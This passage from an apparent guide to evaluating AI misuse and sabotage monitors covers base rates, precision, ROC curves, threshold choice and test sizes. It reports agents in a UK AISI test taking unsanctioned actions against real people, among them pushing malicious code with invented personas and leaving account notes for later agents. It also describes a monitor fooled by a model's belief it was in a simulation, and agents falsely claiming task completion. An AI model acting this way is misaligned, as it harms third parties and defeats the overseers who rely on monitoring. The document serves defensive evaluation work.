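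He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. It suffers one or two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, a figure he estimated from an earlier study of break-ins. Two intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million, the same base rate as in the running example. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each and calculated the precision, which he called the Bayesian detection rate:

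| Recall | False positive rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

(The 1999 version misprints the 66% as 0.66%.) Cutting recall by 30 percentage points lowers precision by only 8 points, while raising the false positive rate a hundredfold reduces precision to almost nothing. Axelsson concluded that designers should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect, rather than the number of harmless events. In his scenario, that means fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events.

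In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any system could meet this target. A longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the target with published test results. Systems that flag anything unusual had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while some systems that look for known attack patterns came close to the target. The best of these results came partly from tests for the US military research agency DARPA on a simulated network. In those tests, detection rates fell sharply for attacks the systems had not met before. False alarms didn't rise similarly, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had changed little between training and testing.

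Axelsson conceded that his base rate was subjective, that some kinds of intrusion are harder to detect than others, and that he had "somewhat skirted" the unit of analysis by fixing it at ten records. A later paper, *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness*, names the unit of analysis and the base-rate fallacy as two key obstacles to measuring intrusion detection systems.

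His answer depends on the unit being counted. An intruder using a stolen password might leave traces in 1,000 records instead of ten. Two such intruders would account for 200 of the day's 100,000 events, and a detector that flagged all 200 could reach 67% precision with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times his target. But the security officer would still have 100 false alarms to review and only two intruders to find. Precision per event would have improved mostly because the detector reported the same two people many times. A buyer should therefore treat several alerts about one session as one alert.

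Axelsson also assumed that the officer could tolerate half the alarms being false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, and research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that they would lose faith in an alarm well before that point. The limit on how many alarms the officer can investigate is therefore separate from the limit on what share of them can be false. The officer could easily investigate three alarms a day, but Axelsson believed that low precision would teach people to ignore even alarms they had time to investigate. (The section on layered monitors and human reviewers discusses fatigue further.)

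More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the fallacy persisted and that the field still did not clearly understand what a low false alarm rate entails. Axelsson invented the base rate in his scenario, so his figure of 1 in 100,000 is not a standard for other monitors. But a buyer can apply his method to their own figures in a few minutes.

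### Screening for spies and for cancer

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to lie detector tests for employees of US government laboratories. Its example has 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a base rate 50 times higher than in the running example. The council assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supported and worked out the results at two settings:

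| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Keep false alarms low | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. To catch 8 spies with 50% precision, the test could wrongly flag only 8 loyal employees, a false positive rate of about 0.08%. The first setting's rate is 16%, about 200 times as high. The council judged the choice between these settings unacceptable and advised against relying on the polygraph for screening. It acknowledged that the test might still deter spies or prompt confessions, since these effects depend on what employees believe about it.

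The designers of a recent blood test for cancer made the opposite trade from the polygraph's first setting, and accepted many misses in return for very few false alarms. Galleri looks for traces of DNA from more than 50 types of cancer. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri trial*, report on three annual rounds of testing in England, among people who were mostly in their fifties to seventies:

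| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 937 | 864 | 1,801 |
| Negative | 2,114 | 193,231 | 195,345 |
| Total | 3,051 | 194,095 | 197,146 |

The test had a recall of 30.7%, a false positive rate of 0.45% and a precision of 52.0%. It missed more than two thirds of the cancers, but about half its positive results were correct.

The invented company's monitor has three times the blood test's recall and less than a quarter of its false positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 900, while a positive blood test multiplies the odds of cancer by 69. But the monitor's precision is 1.8%, compared with the blood test's 52%, because only one session in 50,000 is harmful, while about one in 65 blood tests was of a person with cancer. At the monitor's base rate, the blood test's precision would be about 0.14%.

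The trial also shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on results from a first scan. Precision fell from 58.0% in the first round to 45.8% in the third, and recall fell from 37.2% to 26.7%, although the share of people with cancer hardly changed. Neal and colleagues had expected a decline, because the first round finds cancers that have built up over years, and those left for later rounds may be less advanced or harder to detect. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*, a single-round study of the same test, found a precision of 60.3%, close to that of the English trial's first round. A company that runs a new monitor over years of old logs may likewise find the obvious cases first and get a better result than it will in later months.

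Although the test had good precision, the trial did not meet its main goal of reducing the number of people diagnosed with stage 3 or 4 cancer. According to NHS-Galleri, the tested group did have fewer cancers at stage 4, the most advanced, and more at the early stages.

### When nobody knows the base rate

A company that looks for misuse can estimate the base rate from its own past traffic, which is weaker evidence than the cancer registries used in medicine but still usable. Suppose reviewers read every alert for three months and confirm monthly rates of 15, 18 and 30 harmful sessions per million. The true rates were about 17, 20 and 33 if recall is 90%, but 30, 36 and 60 if recall on real attacks is only 50%. A sensible range for planning would be 17 to 60 per million, perhaps wider if attackers come in waves.

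For a monitor already in use, the company can avoid part of this problem. The formula for tolerable false positives depends on recall (r) and the base rate (p) almost entirely through their product, which is the share of traffic that is both harmful and flagged. The company can measure that share directly by counting confirmed alerts. If reviewers confirm 18 alerts per million sessions, the monitor can produce at most 18 false alarms per million sessions and still have 50% precision, whether it caught 18 of 20 harmful sessions or 18 of 200. The company needs separate figures for recall and the base rate only when it compares a new monitor with the current one or changes the threshold.

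The base rate of sabotage is harder to estimate because companies have recorded few cases, and those happened under unusual conditions. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on a test of seven models' cyber skills, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

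Ten in 122 is a rate of 8.2%, but it isn't a suitable base rate for coding agents used in an office, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed. The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined.

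The 10 runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of a single sustained line of activity and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Other counts give very different rates. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that AISI's 122 runs contained 212,840 messages. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the three incidents in its first review involved six runs. A wider search of its transcripts brought the total to seven. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where the task had no solution within its stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

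| What was counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation | Not given | About 80% |
| Mythos 5 runs at AISI | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| All runs at AISI | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions per message at AISI | 19 per 212,840 | 0.009% |
| Runs in Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Runs per transcript in Anthropic's wider search | 7 per 481 million | 0.0000015% |

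These rates measure different things, since the definitions of harm differ and the wider search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. But a vendor could pick any of them as the base rate of sabotage, and that choice can change the false positive rate a monitor needs by a factor of about six million. To reach 50% precision with 90% recall, a monitor needs a false positive rate below about 8% at AISI's rate per run, and below about 0.000001% at the rate from the wider search.

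A requirement that mentions precision should therefore give a range of base rates and state the precision wanted at each end. In the running example, a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.0182% exactly fits the alert budget. Its precision would be about 1% if 2 sessions per million were harmful and about 50% if 200 per million were. A contract that asks only for 50% precision lets the vendor assume the highest base rate in the range. The company also needs to revise the range whenever it switches to a new model or gives its agents new permissions, as the differences between Mythos 5 and the other models suggest.

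Alternatively, a team can specify an alert budget without using the base rate. The hypothetical company could require its monitor to flag no more than 200 sessions per million, or 0.02%. Anyone can check this by counting alerts, without labelling sessions. This limit may be achievable, since OpenAI's internal monitoring produced roughly one alert per 20,000 trajectories, though nobody knows what that monitor missed.

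A monitor that never flags anything would meet an alert budget, so the buyer must also require a minimum recall on test attacks. The budget also has to allow for a real wave of attacks. If 1,000 sessions in one month were harmful, a monitor with 90% recall would produce 900 real alerts, and the buyer should not penalise the vendor for them. The buyer can apply the limit only to ordinary months or exclude confirmed attacks from the count.

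### When false alarms are cheap

A monitor with low precision can still be useful if a false alarm costs little and a missed attack costs a great deal. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2005) compares expected cost, which takes both into account, with Axelsson's Bayesian detection rate and other measures. In the simplest form of expected cost, acting on alerts is worthwhile if the loss prevented by each real alert, divided by the cost of each false one, is greater than (1 − v) / v, where v is the precision. At 1.8% precision, each real alert must prevent a loss more than about 56 times the cost of a false one.

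Many kinds of harm pass that test easily. If it costs $50 to read an alert, reading all 1,018 costs $50,900, or about $2,800 per harmful session found. A company would pay that to stop the theft of its customer database. Judged on cost alone, the objection is right and 50% precision is an arbitrary target.

Low precision is acceptable in practice when the follow-up has spare capacity and is more accurate than the first alarm. The planners of a cancer screening trial argued this way in *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* (Sasieni, Swanton and Neal, 2025). They estimate that annual screening would give about 100,000 people in England a false positive each year. Doctors there made 2.98 million urgent referrals for suspected cancer in 2022–23, and 94% of those found no cancer, so the false positives would add less than 4% to the number of investigations. The health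 service already accepts 6% precision from referrals because hospitals have better tests to sort out who is ill. This is an argument about an alert budget, and it depends on the hospitals having room for the extra investigations.

A machine can also follow up on flags. Anthropic could accept millions of false flags in its wider search because Claude reviewed them. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A false positive rate that would produce too many flags for a human team to review may be acceptable in either setting.

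The objection fails when a flag leads directly to a penalty. If the invented company suspended every flagged customer, it would suspend people for about 1,000 harmless sessions a month to stop 18 harmful ones. The National Research Council made a similar point about the polygraph. Medicine occasionally uses weak tests to screen for rare conditions, but only if the test is much more accurate than the polygraph or a better test can check the positive results. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the council advised agencies that a failed polygraph should, at most, trigger a detailed investigation and should never be grounds for action against an employee.

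It also fails when reviewers can't read every alert. The invented company might value each caught session at $1 million, but its reviewers can still read only 200 alerts this month. The main harm of a false alarm is then that it keeps them from reading another alert, which could be one of the 18.

Automated follow-up saves reviewers' time, but it can also dismiss real alerts, which is harder to notice. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read the agent's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. If a model that reviews alerts makes the same mistake, the company will miss a real attack. Before accepting low precision because a second stage will filter out the false alarms, a buyer should ask how many of the real alerts that stage keeps.

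## Choosing a threshold on the ROC curve

Most monitors give each session a score and flag those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The invented company's monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate at only one threshold. Without changing the monitor, the company could lower the threshold to catch more harmful sessions, but this would also raise more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies.

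### Signal detection theory

Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar and other electronic receivers, which must pick out faint signals from noise. Psychologists then used it to study how people detect faint lights and sounds. David Green and John Swets wrote the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the theory with a test for glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some cases and diagnose it in some healthy people. Moving the threshold can't eliminate both errors, because a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye. A monitor's scores for harmful and harmless activity overlap in the same way.

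The separation between the two distributions is called d' ("d-prime"). It is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. In the simplest model, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. If z(x) is the point below which a share x of a standard normal distribution lies, then

d' = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

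For the monitor in the running example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.001) is −3.09, so d' is about 4.4. A monitor with 99% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate would need a d' of about 6.0.

In this model, moving the threshold changes both error rates but not d', so d' can distinguish a better monitor from one that merely has a lower threshold. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, reports 86% recall and a 78% false positive rate for a detector based on fixed patterns, and 95% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate for a language model acting as judge. Their recall differs by only 9 percentage points, but the pattern detector's d' is 0.3 and the judge's is 3.3 because their false positive rates are so far apart. The pattern detector does little better than flagging 78% of sessions at random, which would catch about 78% of the rogue ones.

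### The ROC curve and the area under it

An ROC curve plots a monitor's recall on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with each point showing the two rates at one threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the monitor flags nothing. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, until the curve reaches the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply along the left edge before bending to the right.

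Metz (1979) explains in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* that when the condition is rare, the user has to stay in the lower left part of the curve and accept lower recall. For AI monitors, that part is tiny. On a graph 10 centimetres wide, a false positive rate of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge.

The AUC, the area under the whole curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems* (Swets, 1988) recommended ROC analysis because neither the threshold nor the base rate affects it, so it can compare very different systems on a common scale. But for the same reason, a contract that requires a certain AUC doesn't limit how many attacks the monitor misses or how many false alarms it raises.

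In the equal-variance normal model, if Φ is the inverse of z, the AUC is Φ(d' / √2), and recall at a false positive rate f is Φ(d' + z(f)). These formulas give:

| AUC | d' | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 4.4 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.99999 | 6.0 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

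Even a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 would catch only four or five of the company's 20 harmful sessions at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Most of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) comes from thresholds that nobody would use. If only false positive rates up to 0.01% are acceptable, 99.99% of the area is irrelevant (*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, 2018). Two monitors with the same AUC can also perform very differently in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested a monitor prompt released by Meta on two language models. The AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own rule for raising an alert, recall was 90% with Llama and 88% with Claude, but the false positive rates were 17.3% and 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision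 would be 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

Tuning a monitor to raise its AUC may make it worse at the threshold in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retrained a probe, focusing only on its performance at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% limit, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

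Some researchers use a partial AUC, which covers only a range of low false positive rates. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends it for cybersecurity and medicine. The partial AUC is better than the full AUC for comparing monitors, but it still averages over many thresholds, whereas a deployed monitor uses one.

### How real scores depart from the model

The model assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Metz reports that normal curves with different widths fit much of the data from experimental psychology, although nobody can prove that the model holds even in idealised experiments. A good fit in the middle of a distribution is weak evidence about the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless sessions.

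A difference in spread between harmful and harmless scores can by itself make the AUC almost useless for predicting recall. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.95, and the false positive rate is 0.1%. Recall is 22% if the two standard deviations are equal, 62% if the harmful scores' standard deviation is twice that of the harmless scores, and 0.6% if it is half.

Harmless traffic also includes sessions that look like attacks. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented company's harmless sessions is authorised security testing that scores exactly like a real attack. Any threshold that catches 90% of attacks will then also flag 90% of those tests, causing about 900 false alarms a month,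 however well the monitor separates other harmless sessions from attacks.

Harmful sessions may also fail to get the highest scores. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out instructions an attacker has planted. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and at a threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. The AUC was measured per attempt and the detection rate per case, but a buyer who saw only the AUC would have had no reason to expect the probe to miss all 38.

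Finally, tied scores can make some alert counts impossible. If 150 sessions score 96 or more out of 100 and another 750 score exactly 95, a threshold of 96 produces 150 alerts and a threshold of 95 produces 900, so no threshold produces 200. A monitor that returns only a yes or no has a single point on the graph, and changing its prompt can move that point much as changing a threshold would. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine prompts for a language-model monitor. The prompts traded misses against false alarms differently, but none had fewer of both than the original. A vendor who rewrites a monitor's prompt has therefore probably moved its operating point, and the old error rates no longer apply.

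For these reasons, d' works best as a rough check on a vendor's claim. A buyer who is told "99% recall at 0.01% false positives" can work out that this requires a d' of 6.0, compare it with the d' of 3.3 for the judge in *StepShield*, and ask what makes the vendor's task so much easier.

### Three rules for choosing the operating point

Let R(t) be recall and F(t) the false positive rate at threshold t.

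**Limit the false positive rate.** This is the Neyman–Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The company picks a limit α and solves

maximise R(t) subject to F(t) ≤ α

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate within the limit. Neyman and Pearson also proved that the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the session is harmful divided by its probability if the session is harmless. No other score gives higher recall at the same false positive rate.

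METR used this rule when it set its monitor to flag 5% of innocent runs. Antivirus vendors compare products by recall at a fixed false positive rate, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023). To set the threshold, the company needs only a good sample of harmless sessions, and nearly all its traffic is harmless. It doesn't need to know the base rate or put a number on how bad each kind of error is. But choosing α still requires a judgment about how bad false alarms are compared with misses, even if nobody writes that judgment down.

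**Minimise expected cost.** Let p be the base rate, M the cost of a missed harmful session and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per session is

p M (1 − R(t)) + (1 − p) A F(t)

The cost is lowest where the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is also the slope of the ROC curve, equals

((1 − p) / p) × (A / M)

Swets and colleagues give a fuller version, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954 and which also includes the benefits of correct decisions. In the running example, (1 − p) / p is 49,999. If a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $100,000, the best slope is about 25. Under the normal model, the monitor would then raise about 1,740 false alarms a month and catch 18 or 19 of the 20 harmful sessions.

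This rule needs the most information, and the cost of a miss is usually the least certain input. If a miss costs $10,000, the best threshold gives about 280 false alarms and 16 catches. If it costs $1 million, the best threshold gives about 8,300 false alarms and 19 or 20 catches.

**Fill the alert budget.** Reviewers read the sessions with the highest scores until they run out of time. With B alerts for N sessions, the threshold satisfies

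p R(t) + (1 − p) F(t) = B / N

The company can apply this without knowing p, R or F by sorting sessions by score and reviewing the top 200 in a million. Under the normal model, those 200 would include about 16 of the 20 harmful sessions. If the company kept the old threshold and the same reviewers read 200 of the 1,018 alerts at random, they would find only three or four.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) evaluates detectors this way, on agents that wrongly declare a task complete. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, a small specialised detector found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge, but half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

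A fixed budget doesn't adjust to the number of harmful sessions in a month. Reviewers read 200 sessions even if none is harmful, and if 1,000 are harmful they miss at least 800. An attacker could also submit many harmless sessions with high scores to push a real attack out of the top 200.

| Rule | What the company must know | False alarms a month | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of at most 0.1% | Scores of harmless sessions | 1,000 | 18 |
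| Lowest expected cost, at $50 and $100,000 | Both score distributions, base rate and both costs | 1,740 | 18 or 19 |
| The 200 highest scores | Scores of all sessions | 184 | 16 |

A company that monitors offline should probably flag as many sessions as its reviewers can read, and use expected cost to decide whether to hire more reviewers. A monitor that blocks actions has to run before a month's sessions can be ranked, so it needs a threshold fixed in advance. The company can set that threshold by limiting false positives.

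### Who decides the costs

The vendor often ends up choosing the threshold because no one else does. Swets and colleagues describe three early HIV tests whose manufacturers set the thresholds, apparently without publishing their reasons. Two of the tests had the same AUC of 0.97. At the manufacturers' settings, one had 95% recall and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the other had 92% recall and wrongly flagged 5%. The manufacturers had chosen these thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive means discarding a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, even across groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If the costs of errors were constant, that range would move the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold from about 3,000 to near 1.

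The buyer of a monitor should set the threshold, using a table of recall and false positive rates from the vendor, because the vendor suffers little from either misses or false alarms. But the buyer of a misuse monitor isn't the right judge of every harm, since a missed cyberattack may hurt people who are neither its customers nor its staff. The buyer should at least publish how bad it assumed each kind of error to be, so that others can object.

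Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a weight of 5 to the miss rate on attacks, 2 to the false positive rate on harmless prompts about security, and 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The researchers wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but accepted occasional flags on harmless security questions.

Google DeepMind weights the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but this doesn't mean it considers one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack, because the weights apply to rates, not to cases. In the running example, one percentage point of false positives is 10,000 harmless sessions and ten percentage points of misses is two harmful ones, so treating these as equally bad makes one missed attack as bad as 5,000 false alarms. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss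 only as bad as about 100 false alarms. For the invented monitor, weights of 5 and 50 would lead to about 3,300 false alarms a month, far more than its reviewers can read.

The weight of 2 affected only the overall score the researchers used to compare monitors. It did not affect the probes' thresholds, because the data used to set those thresholds contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The researchers had also tried hard limits on false positives, but found the resulting jumps in the score confusing.

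The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The change moved one language-model monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ahead of another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in overall score, although neither model's decisions changed. A security researcher might object that a false alarm on her work counts one twenty-fifth as much as one on an ordinary prompt. A hospital's IT department might want misses to count for far more than 5. Either could recalculate the scores with different weights, because the paper reports the error rates separately.

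### Quoting both rates at one locked threshold

A monitor's recall and false positive rate describe its performance only if they come from the same threshold. Under the normal model, the invented monitor has 99.7% recall if the company accepts a 5% false positive rate, which means 50,000 false alarms a month. At a much stricter threshold, it has 54% recall and a 0.001% false positive rate. A vendor who quotes the better figure from each threshold can advertise "99.7% recall and 0.001% false positives". Achieving both at once would require a d' of 7.0, and the invented monitor's d' is 4.4.

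The vendor must also lock the threshold before running the test. Otherwise it can always report 100% recall by setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring attack in the test, even though the next attack might score lower. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates this kind of threshold and the higher false positive rate that results. Choosing thresholds from test scores can be legitimate for studying a detector, as in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which warns that its thresholds are not meant for deployment.

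Thresholds locked before a test often perform worse than intended. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate on one set of cases, but two of the monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20% on new cases. Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in their training data, but one detector caught only 68% of the attacks in the test data. Neither problem would have been visible if the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the test data. A buyer should therefore ask for the threshold, the date the vendor locked it, and both error rates from a later test.

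### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Unlike the ROC curve, it depends on the base rate, so it shows how many alerts are false when true cases are rare. The invented monitor's ROC curve looks almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999, but its precision is 1.8% at 90% recall, 8% at 79% recall and 50% at 55% recall. A monitor that flagged at random would have a precision of 0.002%, the base rate, at every threshold.

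The area under the precision-recall curve is a common alternative to the AUC for rare events. For one detector with an AUC of 0.879, Abbasi and colleagues found an area of 0.52 with attacks making up 10% of sessions, 0.23 at 2%, and 0.16 at 1%. Areas from tests with different base rates are therefore not comparable unless they are recalculated for the same base rate.

A monitor with a larger precision-recall area can still be the worse choice at the threshold in use. In the same study, a simple detector based on agents' behaviour had an area of 0.15 at a 2% attack rate, while Meta's prompt running on Llama had 0.09. When Abbasi and colleagues set both to catch about 80% of attacks, the prompt had the higher precision, 8.3% compared with 5.4%. The simple detector's area was larger because of its precision at stricter thresholds, where it would miss more attacks. They report both the precision-recall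 area and the ROC area, and note a dispute about whether the former is generally the better summary for rare events.

A precision-recall curve is more useful than the area under it, because a buyer can look up the precision at the recall they need. If the vendor's test had an unrealistic base rate, the buyer can redraw the curve by using Bayes' theorem to recalculate the precision at each threshold from the recall, the false positive rate and their own base rate.

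## How many test cases a stated error rate needs

A vendor measures recall and the false positive rate on a limited number of cases, so both figures are estimates. A monitor that flags 9 of 10 test attacks and one that flags 900 of 1,000 both have a measured recall of 90%, but the first result is less certain. A monitor with a true recall of only 61% would flag at least 9 of 10 attacks one time in twenty, while a monitor would need a true recall of 88% to flag at least 900 of 1,000 that often. A buyer should therefore ask for a confidence bound, which is the worst error rate that is still plausible given the test results, at a stated confidence level.

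### Confidence bounds and the rule of three

A method for calculating 95% confidence bounds should give a correct bound in at least 95% of tests, provided that the test cases are independent and resemble those the monitor will meet. The Clopper–Pearson method, often called the exact method, guarantees this. If a monitor flags s of n harmful cases, the lower bound on its recall is the value of r that solves

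Σ (from k = s to n) C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) = 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The left side is the probability that a monitor with recall r would flag s or more of the n cases.

If the monitor misses nothing, the equation becomes r^n = 0.05. The highest plausible miss rate at 95% confidence is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it applies to any set of independent trials with no failures. A monitor that catches all 300 test attacks could still miss about 1% of attacks.

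The Wilson method replaces the sum with an approximation based on the normal distribution. If p is the measured recall and z is 1.645, the lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains both methods for people who test detection instruments. The two methods usually give similar results. For 90 flags in 100 cases, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 83.6% and the Wilson lower bound is 84.0%.

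The two methods differ more when the monitor makes no errors. Under the Wilson method, 25 attacks without a miss are enough to support a claim of 90% recall, while Clopper–Pearson requires 29. A monitor with exactly 90% recall would catch all 25 about 7% of the time, so the Wilson bound gives less than the stated 95% confidence here. The Wald interval, the simplest textbook formula, is much worse because after a perfect score it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the monitor is certain never to fail.

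A contract should name the method used to calculate the bound and state whether the bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower end is lower than a one-sided 95% bound. If a monitor catches 29 of 29 attacks, the one-sided lower bound on its catch rate is 90.2%, and the lower end of the two-sided interval is 88.1%. This section uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds unless it says otherwise.

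### The number of cases

The table gives the smallest number of test cases that supports each claim at 95% confidence. These are harmful cases for recall and harmless cases for the false positive rate, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Claim | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Recall of at least 99%, or a false positive rate of at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
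| Recall of at least 99.9%, or a false positive rate of at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| False positive rate of at most 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

Each additional nine in the claim multiplies the number of cases by about ten. A single error raises the number by more than half.

The smallest test is cheap, but it rejects many good monitors. The AFGROW DTD Handbook's *POD Analysis*, part of a guide to designing aircraft that can tolerate damage, points out that an inspection system with a true detection rate of 97.6% has only an even chance of finding 29 cracks out of 29. Larger tests that allow a few misses are fairer to the vendor and no easier for a bad monitor to pass:

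| Attacks in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with 90% recall | With 95% recall | With 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 5% | 59% | Over 99% |

(The handbook has a similar list of test sizes. Its entry for three misses is 75 cases, which falls just short of 95% confidence, so a buyer should use 76.)

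A monitor whose true recall is exactly 90%, like the one in the running example, will fail a test of a 90% recall claim about 95% of the time, however large the test is, so its vendor should claim less. With 90 catches in 100 attacks, the vendor can claim recall of at least 83.6%. To claim about 88% at the same catch rate, the vendor needs roughly 600 attacks.

The buyer must also decide whether a monitor has to be shown to meet the target, or is accepted unless it is shown to fall short. Lu describes a test of the second kind for an instrument that is supposed to detect at least 95% of sources. The tester rejects the instrument only if the results show that it falls short, which in 20 trials means 16 or fewer detections. Under this rule, an instrument that detects only 80% of sources has a 41% chance of being accepted. A buyer who wants evidence that the monitor is good enough should require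 the lower bound on recall to exceed the target. Failing to show that recall is below 95% is much weaker evidence, and it happens more easily in a smaller test.

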